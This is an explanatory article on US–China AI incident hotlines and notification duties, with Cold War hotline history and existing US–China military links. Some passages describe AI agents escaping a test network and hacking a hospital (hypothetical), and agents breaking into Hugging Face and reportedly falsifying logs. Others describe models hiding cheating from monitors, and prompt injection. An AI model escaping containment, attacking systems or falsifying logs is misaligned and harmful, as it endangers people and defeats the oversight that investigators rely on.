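# US–China crisis communication and incident notification for AI

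## What crisis lines and incident notices are for

US–China crisis communication on artificial intelligence (AI) means the lines, notices and meetings through which each government can warn the other that an AI system has caused, or may soon cause, serious harm across their borders. The two governments already have telephone links for military and political emergencies. In September 2026 they agreed to add a channel for AI incidents. In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described it as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents.

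Crisis lines and incident notices are for cases like this one. An American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. The agent gets out of the test network and breaks into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu, which has to close its emergency ward. Chinese investigators can trace the intrusion to American servers, but they cannot tell whether the US government ordered it, a criminal hijacked the agent, or nobody meant it to happen. Their superiors want to know that same night whether it was an attack. A Chinese agent could likewise break into the computers of a power network in Texas.

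Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave nearly the same example, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026). The article also reports that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the break-in as a reason for the two governments to keep talking.

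### How an accident could become a confrontation

A government that suffers harm may be unsure who caused it and whether they meant to, but still feel pressure to respond before anything worse happens. If it does respond, and the other government never knew about the original harm, that government may mistake the response for an unprovoked attack.

In an essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argues that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. She adds that they may increasingly read failures as signs of hostile intent.

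American officials and analysts have rehearsed that stage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND, a US research organisation, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide.

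In the first half, the players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue agent was behind it, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also pushed them towards more aggressive options.

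The exercise was role-play, and RAND wrote the scenario to bring out the loss of control over AI. One of the four groups was mostly junior analysts. Everyone played the American side, so the exercise gives no evidence of how officials in Beijing would reason. But the central finding, that two explanations of the same damage call for opposite treatment of China, probably does not depend much on who took part.

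A message could break the sequence at several points. If Washington learns of the escaped agent early enough, a warning could give the hospital time to disconnect its systems, which may prevent the harm. After the harm, a message that identifies the agent, its owner and its original task gives Chinese officials an explanation other than attack. A list of the servers the agent is using, and word that the company has shut them down, would reduce the fear of a second attack. None of these messages would be proof of innocence, because a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to send the same ones.

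There also has to be time for the message to arrive. RAND's players found some measures that make sense whoever is responsible, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that may be compromised. A government that starts with those can delay choosing between confronting China and working with it, though it would have less room to delay in a military standoff. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* warns that the advantages of rapid offensive moves increase the desire to take significant risks, including Chinese pre-emptive action against US forces. An unexplained power cut would be harder to wait out during a dispute over Taiwan than in a quiet month.

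### Four tools that people often confuse

The tools for sending such a message and making it credible are confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notice, data exchange or rules of behaviour that lower the chance of misreading the other side without limiting its forces. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI hosted with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, lists crisis hotlines and incident sharing as separate measures for AI. Everyday usage is less precise. VOA, for example, uses "hotline", "channel" and "mechanism for incident notification" for what may be one arrangement or several.

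A crisis line, or hotline, is a standing link between named offices of two governments, set up in advance for emergencies. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Ruhl (2024) notes in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that Soviet diplomats in Washington had until then relied on a telegraph runner to take their messages to the Western Union office. In 1998, the United States and China announced a presidential telephone link so that their leaders could communicate "rapidly, directly and candidly", in the words of the announcement quoted by War on the Rocks. A line is useful because it can carry any message, including a question about an event that nobody foresaw. In the hospital case, Beijing could call and ask what is going on. But a line doesn't oblige either government to call or answer. Ruhl, who wants an AI hotline, concedes that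 establishing one would not be enough, since both sides would have to use it.

Incident notification is a duty for one government to inform another, under agreed conditions, that a specified kind of event has happened or may happen. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which states adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, is an example. It applies when a nuclear accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state concerned must then report the time, place and nature of the accident "forthwith" (United Nations treaty series, 1986). Under such a duty, a government can receive a warning before it knows there is anything to ask about. The duty also gives officials less discretion to keep an embarrassing failure quiet.

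How binding the duty to notify should be is open to dispute. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh (2026) of IAPS, an AI policy research institute, propose a voluntary arrangement. They prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because the latter suggests regulation. They argue mainly from feasibility, since a channel that imposes no enforceable commitments is easy to set up. The drawback is that silence is less informative. A government that hears nothing under a binding rule can at least infer that the other side either knows of no incident or is breaking its word, whereas under a voluntary arrangement the other side may simply have chosen not to call.

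A regular dialogue lets officials agree on what their words mean before an emergency, though it is useless in the first hour of one. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, 2026) proposes a standing dialogue to work out shared definitions and notification procedures, exchange information routinely, and jointly review each incident. Neither a telephone call nor a notice can provide such a review. If the Chengdu hospital's attacker really was a runaway test, the two sides could go through the evidence afterwards and correct whatever went wrong in their messages. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also mention the need for "a habit of talking" in the title of *Before the first AI crisis*.

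Rules of behaviour are agreements about what each side will or won't do, whether or not the two are in contact. The usual precedent is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which governs how warships and aircraft behave near each other. In a recent AI example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rules can prevent an incident, which the other tools mostly cannot, and they give each side a standard for judging the other's conduct. They help less with accidents, because an AI agent that neither government directs may hack a hospital even if both have forbidden such attacks.

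Governments can combine crisis lines and incident notices. The US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 emphasized using the existing hotline to communicate about nuclear weapons accidents, and Ruhl suggests a similar agreement for AI.

### Why an AI incident is harder to report than a collision or a launch

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines AI agents as systems "that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world". Most current agents are built around a language model. Software called a scaffold gives the model instructions and connects it to tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a bank account. In each round, the model writes out some reasoning and chooses an action, a tool carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model for the next round. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible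 evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a run may take a handful of rounds or thousands, sometimes with several agents working at once. The person who sets the goal may see none of these steps.

The older agreements dealt with objects that governments owned. A state knows when it plans to test a missile, so the 1971 agreement could require each side to announce planned launches beyond its territory in the direction of the other, as the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) records. Nobody can announce an accident with an AI agent in advance. Warship collisions are also unplanned, but each navy has a captain on the spot, and the damage stays where the ships are.

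An AI agent often belongs to a private company, and the government that has to explain its behaviour may know less about it than the company's engineers do. Smith and colleagues found that players had a similar worry, that US officials would depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks for information. There may also be little time to respond. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an AI system from a third country starts to gather resources on the stock markets and tries to reach critical infrastructure, and Beijing and Washington have perhaps only minutes to act together. Other incidents could unfold more slowly, but software, unlike a damaged ship, can copy itself to new machines.

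Intent is also hard to judge. An agent may do harm because its developer trained it badly, because it misunderstood a request, or because someone planted instructions for it in an email or web page (prompt injection). In the last case, an American company's agent may be following commands from anywhere, and the company is itself a victim. Ezell and colleagues sort such causes into faults in the system, circumstances of its use, and errors in the agent's processing, and several can contribute to one incident.

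To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, details of the system's tools and the model's written reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* points out that a model's intent often shows in its reasoning before it shows in its actions. This gives investigators an advantage they lack with human adversaries, who leave no record of their reasoning, but they cannot count on it. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which models penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide the behaviour, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident reportedly tried to falsify logs. The records may also contain users' private data and company secrets, which a developer will hesitate to give to its own government, let alone a foreign one.

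### The six steps of a notification

Between the agent's escape and a calmer decision in Beijing there are six steps, and each has to work.

1. Someone detects the event. The company may notice that its agent has left the test network, or the hospital may notice the intruder first.
2. The company tells its government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh call the existing systems in both countries underdeveloped. Building one involves a good many choices: Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count seven dimensions, among them who reports to whom, which events count and whether the law compels reporting.
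3. Officials judge the event against a reporting threshold, the agreed test that decides whether they must notify the other side. If the test is too strict, they stay silent about things that matter. If it is too loose, the important message arrives among dozens of trivial ones.
4. They send a message through a point of contact, the named office or official on each side. Triolo expects that this would take dedicated technical staff.
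5. The other side receives the message and believes it.
6. The other side's response changes. The message has to reach the people who are choosing the response before they have chosen, and it has to contain something they can use.

The process fails if any step does. If the company's lawyers hold the report for three days, it makes no difference how good the line is or how much the two governments trust each other. The victim can call to ask, but the second step is still necessary, because an American official who has heard nothing from the company can only reply that he knows of no such agent. If the agent's origin comes out a week later, his honest answer will look like a lie.

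As an illustration with invented figures, if each of the six steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A flawless line at the fourth step would raise this only to 59%. If companies tell their governments in just one case out of five, and the other steps stay the same, the chain works about 12% of the time, and a flawless line raises this to 13%. Real steps are not independent, since poor logs at the start also make a message harder to believe at the end. The comparison still gives a reason to look for the weakest step before spending much effort on the line.

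## How the Washington–Moscow lines were used in crises

Washington and Moscow set up the first crisis line between nuclear rivals in 1963, and historians can now read the messages their leaders exchanged over it throughout one war. The two governments later added duties to notify each other, rules for warships, staffed offices and a channel for cyber incidents. Their experience is the best evidence on how much a fast, reliable link helps when other steps in notification may fail.

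### From twelve hours to seventeen minutes

In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, the two leaders had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels. A conciliatory letter from the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. A second, harsher letter followed the next day. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes President John F. Kennedy and his advisers struggling with contradictory letters and guessing what Moscow intended. Khrushchev resorted to broadcasting a reply on Radio Moscow, which was faster than sending it through diplomats.

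Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy, and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct link in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). After the crisis, the negotiations took about six months. The US and Soviet governments signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

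The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) they signed is very short. It establishes a link for use in an emergency and makes each government responsible for keeping its own end running and delivering messages promptly to its leader. It doesn't list the events that call for a message or require either government to send one. This was deliberate, at least on the American side. The United States had argued in a working paper of December 1962 that specifying every use in advance was neither necessary nor desirable.

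An annex specifies a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a back-up radio circuit through Tangier. Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, and the receiving side would translate, so each side gave the other four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet. Each side also prepared the code tapes for the messages it would send. The first American test message, on 30 August, was the typing-practice sentence about the quick brown fox, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*. Maranzani writes on the History website that operators have tested the system every hour since 1963.

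The original proposal was for a telephone. Simon and Simon explain that the planners chose text because a call could produce hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, awkward phrases and mistranslations, whereas a written message gives the reader time to think. Using text caused little delay. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, a set of declassified documents, includes the operators' notes on one Soviet message from the most dangerous morning of that war. The notes show that Moscow sent it at 8:48 a.m. Washington time and it arrived at 8:52. A translator had a rough version ready at 9:00, and President Lyndon Johnson received it at 9:05. Transmission took four of those seventeen minutes. Johnson approved his answer at 9:30, so the American side spent longer deciding what to say than receiving the message.

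### Twenty messages in six days

The line carried no substantive message until 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt and the Six-Day War began. The Soviet Union had armed Egypt and Syria, the United States backed Israel, and either could have been drawn in. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the first message came from Premier Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. and urged Johnson to use his influence on Israel, and 20 messages had been sent by 10 June. A White House diary cited by The Liberty Incident, a private website that publishes declassified texts, lists nine from Moscow and eleven from Washington. One of the eleven was a telegram between foreign ministers that Washington sent again over the line. The official record contradicts Maranzani's popular account, which says Johnson used the line first, to warn of US military movements.

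Neither side used the line in the three weeks before the 1967 Six-Day War. During those weeks Egypt expelled United Nations troops from the Sinai Peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran, a step Israel regarded as an act of war. Johnson and Kosygin corresponded by ordinary letter, and Kosygin did not answer Johnson's appeal of 28 May. A leader who wanted to prevent the war would have had good reason to use the line then.

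Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leadership drafted Kosygin's first message of 5 June before the fighting started. It mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Jordan and Syria had been fighting for hours, and nothing in it was too urgent for normal channels. Kosygin had also inspected the hotline machine beforehand and said that he might need it soon. On this reading, he was playing for time while Arab armies fought on, though Simon and Simon admit that Moscow may not have known how far the war had spread. Johnson replied politely in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, agreeing that great states had a duty to end the war quickly.

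Two later exchanges had clearer effects. Egypt had accused American aircraft of joining Israel's attack, and Soviet media repeated the charge. American diplomats complained to no effect. On 6 June Johnson told Kosygin to check for himself, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow then asked the crews of its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had taken part. They said no, and the accusation disappeared from Soviet media. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson about the inquiry, so American officials kept rebutting a claim that Kosygin had never believed.

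On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and Johnson sent aircraft to the scene. Soviet commanders could have mistaken them for the start of an American intervention. Johnson wrote to Kosygin to explain where the aircraft were going and why. This was the only time in the war that the American side opened an exchange. Kosygin first learned of the attack from this message. He passed the explanation to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson calls this a very successful use of the line and says it made a big impression on the Russians.

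The Liberty message is the closest thing in these records to an incident notification, because the government whose forces were about to cause alarm explained what they were doing before the other side had to ask. In the carriers exchange, Kosygin could check Johnson's assurance against reports from the Soviet fleet. A government that receives a similar assurance about software may have no independent way to check it.

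On the morning of 10 June, Israel was still advancing in Syria despite a ceasefire. Kosygin wrote that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, including military ones, and that a clash between the superpowers could lead to "a grave catastrophe". The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* describes Thompson checking the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military", while another official left to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire. Johnson made no counter-threat over the line. He told Kosygin that Israel was about to stop, and asked him to speak to Syria, where the United States no longer had an embassy. The two sides exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

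Johnson also moved the US Sixth Fleet towards Syria without telling Kosygin. Miller concludes that the line intensified the crisis at this moment because it delivered an ultimatum directly to the president. Simon and Simon also call the ultimatum reckless and credit the outcome mainly to level-headed American officials. In the line's defense, Kosygin would probably have found another way to threaten Johnson, and the line let Johnson answer within the hour. But the memorandum did nothing to prevent Kosygin from using the line to make a threat.

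Leaders also exchanged messages faster than other officials could keep up. The Soviet leadership agreed on the text of a message in the early hours of 6 June and sent it about ten hours later. By the time Johnson's reply arrived, the two ambassadors at the United Nations were already negotiating, and the American had to summarize the reply for his Soviet counterpart. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer arranged a lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would respond to an intervention, but the leaders finished their exchange before his report could be useful.

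### Pressure in 1971, a late appeal in 1973

After 1967, the line was not used again until the India–Pakistan war of 1971. Henry Kissinger, then President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that he and an aide drafted a message for it "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter said he used it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to send the toughest message of his presidency. Miller takes both cases as evidence that a government can use a hotline to calm a crisis or to inflame it.

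The Yom Kippur War of October 1973, in which Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, tested the line again. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, count 30 messages between Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that month, only eight of which went over the hotline. They argue that Nixon and Brezhnev had built enough trust before the war to keep to their established channels, which by then were also faster. When Kissinger learned that an attack was imminent, he suggested that the Soviet ambassador call Moscow over the hotline to show that he had nothing to hide. The ambassador used the White House switchboard instead because he regarded the hotline as reserved for the leaders.

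Brezhnev wrote first, on 23 October, after Israel ignored a ceasefire that the superpowers had just arranged. The two leaders exchanged five messages that day. Nixon took responsibility for Israel's conduct, said that the United States had demanded an immediate halt, and accepted a second United Nations resolution although he disliked parts of it. The fighting continued. On 24 October Brezhnev threatened to send troops alone if the Americans would not join him, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces. Neither leader used the hotline during that confrontation, the most dangerous of the war. Brezhnev waited eight hours for Nixon's reply, but faster equipment would not have shortened the wait, because both leaders already had fast channels.

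Brezhnev used the hotline again late on 26 October. Nixon answered twice, the second time to report that Israel had let a supply convoy through to a surrounded Egyptian army, whose relief mattered a great deal to Moscow. By then the Soviet government had backed down and a ceasefire was taking hold, so these three messages did more to wind down the crisis than to avert a clash.

### Other causes of restraint

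Leaders kept using the hotline even after it lost its advantage in speed. Simon and Simon (2020) argue that they did so because the line works as a symbol. By choosing it, a leader acts as if he trusts his counterpart and invites him to do the same, which sociologists call altercasting. Simon and Simon expect this to work only if both leaders regard the situation as a crisis, the messages stay private, and the two do not already trust each other enough. The resulting trust is limited and temporary, consisting of a shared belief that neither wants a nuclear war.

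The 1967 crisis offers some support for this. Kosygin's letter of 27 May had blamed Johnson and threatened to help the victims of any Israeli attack, while his first hotline message asked for joint pressure on both sides' allies. He later told Egypt's ambassador that Johnson had personally assured him that the United States was not involved. But he also mentioned that Soviet intelligence had seen no unusual activity, so it is hard to say how much the assurance itself persuaded him. The same scholars also argued in their earlier article that the first hotline message was probably a diversion, drafted in advance. If they were right, its friendlier tone is weak evidence of trust.

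The theory also has a selection problem, which the paper acknowledges, because it is based on two crises that ended well. The paper lists other explanations for the superpowers' restraint: deterrence, the balance of conventional and nuclear forces, how much each had at stake, and control over allies. In June 1967 Israel had completed its capture of the Golan Heights and was ready to stop, which gave Moscow much of what it was demanding. Even the Liberty message had a substitute, since American diplomats sent the same news through the embassies. The hotline delivered it first, which may have mattered if Soviet commanders were already watching the aircraft, but nobody can say what they would have done before the embassy message arrived.

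The surviving evidence also makes the line look more successful than it was. Simon and Simon know of eleven occasions on which either side used it during the Cold War, but in 2017 they could readily obtain the correspondence only for 1967. A leader who decides not to write, as Kosygin apparently did in late May 1967, may leave no document for historians to study, and later accounts rarely count such decisions among the line's failures. The records show that the line helped leaders correct particular mistakes about ships and aircraft, but not that it prevented a war between the superpowers.

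### Notices that did not wait for a crisis

The 1963 memorandum left the decision to send a message entirely to the leaders. The accidents agreement of 30 September 1971 reduced that discretion by requiring each government to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of nuclear war. It also covered unidentified objects detected by missile-warning systems and certain planned missile launches. The two sides were to use the hotline for urgent messages, and they agreed the same day to move it to satellites.

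The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more frequent problem, which was American and Soviet warships shadowing and harassing each other. In May 1967, an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear, banned simulated attacks, provided signals for announcing manoeuvres, and required the two navies to review incidents every year. Miller says the purpose was to let the navies sort out mishaps before they reached political leaders. Even if collisions fell afterwards, that would not show that better communication was the cause, because the agreement also changed how captains had to steer, and relations between the superpowers were improving. The United States and China have a looser counterpart in the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, under which officers meet to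 discuss safety.

By the 1980s some experts wanted a permanent institution in addition to the hotline. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Staff are on duty there around the clock to exchange the notices that arms-control agreements require, such as the date and target area of a missile test. Under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, or about six a day, compared with 20 hotline messages during the entire 1967 war.

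Routine notifications have benefits that hourly test messages do not. Duty officers learn the forms, notice when an expected message is missing, and can ask about a strange one without involving a president. Advance notice of a missile test also gives radar crews an innocent explanation before they detect the launch. Inspections and satellites let each government check many of the reports, so staff receiving a new message knew that earlier ones had been accurate. It is harder to identify a crisis that the centres prevented, because if they worked well, none might have developed. Political disputes can also interrupt the notifications. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped sending most of the treaty's notices, although it said that it would continue to announce missile launches under an older agreement.

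### The election warning of 2016 and the line of 2022

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended these arrangements to computer networks by agreeing on three links. Technical teams would exchange information about malicious software, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal questions about cyber incidents, and a direct voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. The arrangement provided for cases like that of the Chengdu hospital.

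The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. According to a Washington Post reconstruction published the following June, Washington told Moscow through the risk-reduction channel that it had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia against American election systems, and that it would regard meddling as unacceptable interference. Moscow confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, when it denied the accusation. The message went through the newer cyber arrangement, although news reports called the channel the "red phone" and Simon and Simon's 2020 article mentions the warning as a use of the hotline.

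The message had little visible effect. US officials reported no disruption of the voting by Russian hackers on election day. The warning may have deterred some, but its effect cannot be separated from that of two earlier warnings, Obama's to Putin in person in September and US agencies' public accusation of Russia on 7 October. WikiLeaks went on publishing stolen Democratic emails until the election. The quick receipt shows that the link and its staff performed well. The difficulty was that Washington was accusing the government it believed had ordered the operation, which had strong reason to deny it. Moscow might have responded differently to a message about an accident, because it would then have had an interest in explaining what happened.

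American and Russian officers opened another line on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine. It connected the US European Command in Germany with the Russian defence ministry to help the two militaries avoid accidental clashes. In late November a US official told Reuters that the United States had used it once, to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. The official did not say what the call achieved.

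An earlier line, for Syria, was far busier, with as many as ten or twelve calls a day in 2017, according to press reports that Miller cites. American and Russian aircraft were flying missions over the same country, so each call could settle something practical, such as which aircraft would be where that afternoon. American pilots were not flying missions over Ukraine, so officers had much less to arrange, which may largely explain why the Ukraine line was used only once in nine months.

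## The US–China military and leaders' lines, and the calls that went unanswered

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their presidents since 1998 and an encrypted line between their defence ministries since 2008. Their military officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, and the two governments have agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that come close to each other. These arrangements resemble much of what Washington and Moscow built during the Cold War. But in several of the worst crises since 1999, American officials tried to reach Chinese leaders or generals and waited hours, days or months for a conversation.

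When Washington has tried a hotline to Beijing, somebody there has usually known that the Americans wanted to talk, but nobody has agreed to. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, gave a slightly misleading picture in 2021 when he complained that, the few times Washington had tried one, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room.

### What the two governments have set up

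The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy and air force, is at the Chinese end of most of these arrangements.

| Line or agreement | Date | The two ends | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' telephone link | 1998 | The two presidents | Direct conversation between leaders |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | January 1998 | US Indo-Pacific Command and the Chinese navy, with other officers | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air |
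| Defense Telephone Link | Agreed 2007–2008; first call April 2008 | The two defence ministries | Encrypted calls between ministers and senior officers |
| Memorandum on notifying major military activities | November 2014; crisis annex September 2015 | The two defence ministries | Voluntary notice of new policies and exercises; the annex covers crisis notices over the Defense Telephone Link |
| Memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air | November 2014; air annex September 2015 | Commanders of ships and aircraft | Safe distances, manoeuvres and radio contact |
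| Cybercrime hotline | Agreed September 2015 | US justice and homeland security departments; Chinese public security ministry | Raising problems with requests for help in cybercrime cases |
| Space contact | 2015 | US and Chinese satellite-tracking organisations | Warnings of possible collisions in orbit |
| Joint staff dialogue | August 2017 | Staffs of the two countries' top officers | Talks on reducing the risk of a crisis |
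| Theatre commanders' calls | Agreed November 2023; first call September 2024 | US Indo-Pacific Command; PLA regional commands | Contact between the officers whose forces meet |

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin first used the leaders' line in May 1998, to discuss India's nuclear tests.

To hold a call on the Defense Telephone Link, staff on one side must request it, and staff on the other must agree and set a time. This works well enough for planned conversations. In 2015 the two ministries tried to adapt the link to emergencies by adding a procedure for notifying each other of a military crisis, but the procedure still depends on the receiving side's willingness to talk.

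The 2014 memoranda come closer to incident notification and to the US–Soviet rules for warships. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reports in *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成* that they and the 2015 air annex set out how ships and aircraft should behave at close quarters and how the two sides should notify each other. Neither memorandum is legally binding. Officers use the MMCA meetings to review past encounters, so the MMCA doesn't help while an encounter is happening.

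The 2015 arrangements for cybercrime and space are the closest existing models for handling an AI incident, because they deal with computer networks and with equipment that private companies often own. The cybercrime hotline could in principle carry a question about the Chengdu hospital, but its narrow purpose is to let senior officials step in when one country's police have asked the other's for help and the request has stalled. The dialogue that supported the hotline met only once under the first Trump administration, in October 2017, and then lapsed.

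### Belgrade in 1999 and Hainan in 2001

Late on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said its targeters had used faulty maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Clinton expressed regret in public, wrote to Jiang and tried to telephone him. Meanwhile, crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts. Jiang did not take Clinton's call until 14 May, although he had spoken to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, on 10 May.

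Clinton describes the eventual conversation in his memoir, *My Life*. He apologised again and said he was sure Jiang did not think he would knowingly attack the embassy. Jiang agreed, but said he believed that people in the Pentagon or the CIA who opposed better relations with China might have rigged the maps. The call left this suspicion intact. Clinton could vouch for his own intentions but not for those of everyone who had handled the target list, and a president explaining a runaway AI agent would have the same difficulty.

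The next crisis began on 1 April 2001, when a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane, with 24 people on board, landed without permission at a military airfield on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally. He telephoned Chinese officials all day but could not reach anyone who would talk. About twelve hours after the collision, an assistant foreign minister received him and blamed the American crew.

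For twelve hours Washington did not know whether its crew was safe, and each military put together its own version of who had hit whom. The delay was shorter than the one after Belgrade, and the foreign ministry saw the ambassador on the day of the accident. Still, by the time serious negotiations started, both governments had taken public positions that were hard to give up. China released the crew after eleven days, when Prueher signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without clearance. In September, officers from both sides met on Guam under the MMCA to discuss the collision.

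The defence ministries had no line of their own in 2001. The Defense Telephone Link, which was set up later, would have made it easier for Prueher's colleagues in the Pentagon to ask for a conversation, but it would not have given anyone in Beijing an agreed version of the facts or permission to discuss them.

### Two calls that Beijing answered

In late October 2020, just before the US presidential election, the US and Chinese militaries held a meeting of a new Crisis Communications Working Group. The South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* describes rumours at the time that the Trump administration planned to attack Chinese-claimed islands in the South China Sea, and calls the rumours unfounded. Collin Koh, a research fellow in Singapore, told the newspaper that Chinese policymakers had been complaining that it was getting harder to communicate with their American counterparts.

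US intelligence had detected the same fear. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee in September 2021 that he had responded by calling General Li Zuocheng, his nearest counterpart in the PLA, on 30 October 2020. The defence secretary had directed him to make the call, and eight other people listened in. On 31 December the Chinese side asked for a second call, which took place on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. Milley summarised his message as "We are not going to attack you."

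These calls resemble President Johnson's 1967 message about the American carriers more than anything that happened in 1999 or 2001. China feared an attack that the United States was not planning, and Milley told Li so. Li answered both times. Whether he believed Milley is less clear, because Beijing has published no account of the conversations and Milley was defending himself when he described them. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa had reported that Milley also promised to warn Li before any attack, and critics accused him of going behind the president's back. The Chinese request for a second call suggests either that the October call had been worthwhile or that Chinese officers were still worried and thought Milley was worth asking.

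### A complaint from the Chinese side

In December 2021, China told the United Nations that its crewed space station had twice had to move to avoid Starlink satellites, which the American company SpaceX operates. The United States replied that neither approach had met its criteria for an emergency warning, that it would have notified China's point of contact directly if a collision had been at all likely, and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to get in touch. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that Chinese officials had sent several emails and received no reply.

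Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the emails, but neither government disputes that the satellites came near the station. The two governments had a working contact but no shared threshold for reporting, so the Americans could stay silent in good faith about an event that the Chinese considered dangerous to their astronauts. For that reason, and because the satellites belonged to a company, this minor incident may resemble an AI accident more closely than any other between the two countries.

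### Suspended talks and a shot-down balloon

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China, which regards the island as its territory, began large military exercises around it. On 5 August its foreign ministry cancelled talks between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings. That week, Politico reported that Chinese officials had not responded to several attempts by Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, to call their counterparts.

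A few days later, Wu Qian, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, said that the United States had created the tension in the Taiwan Strait and had to bear the consequences, and that "communication requires sincerity". American officials replied that cutting off contact during large exercises was irresponsible because it raised the chance of an accident. Austin still met the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia that November. But as UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* notes, the MMCA meetings did not resume until April 2024, twenty months after the suspension.

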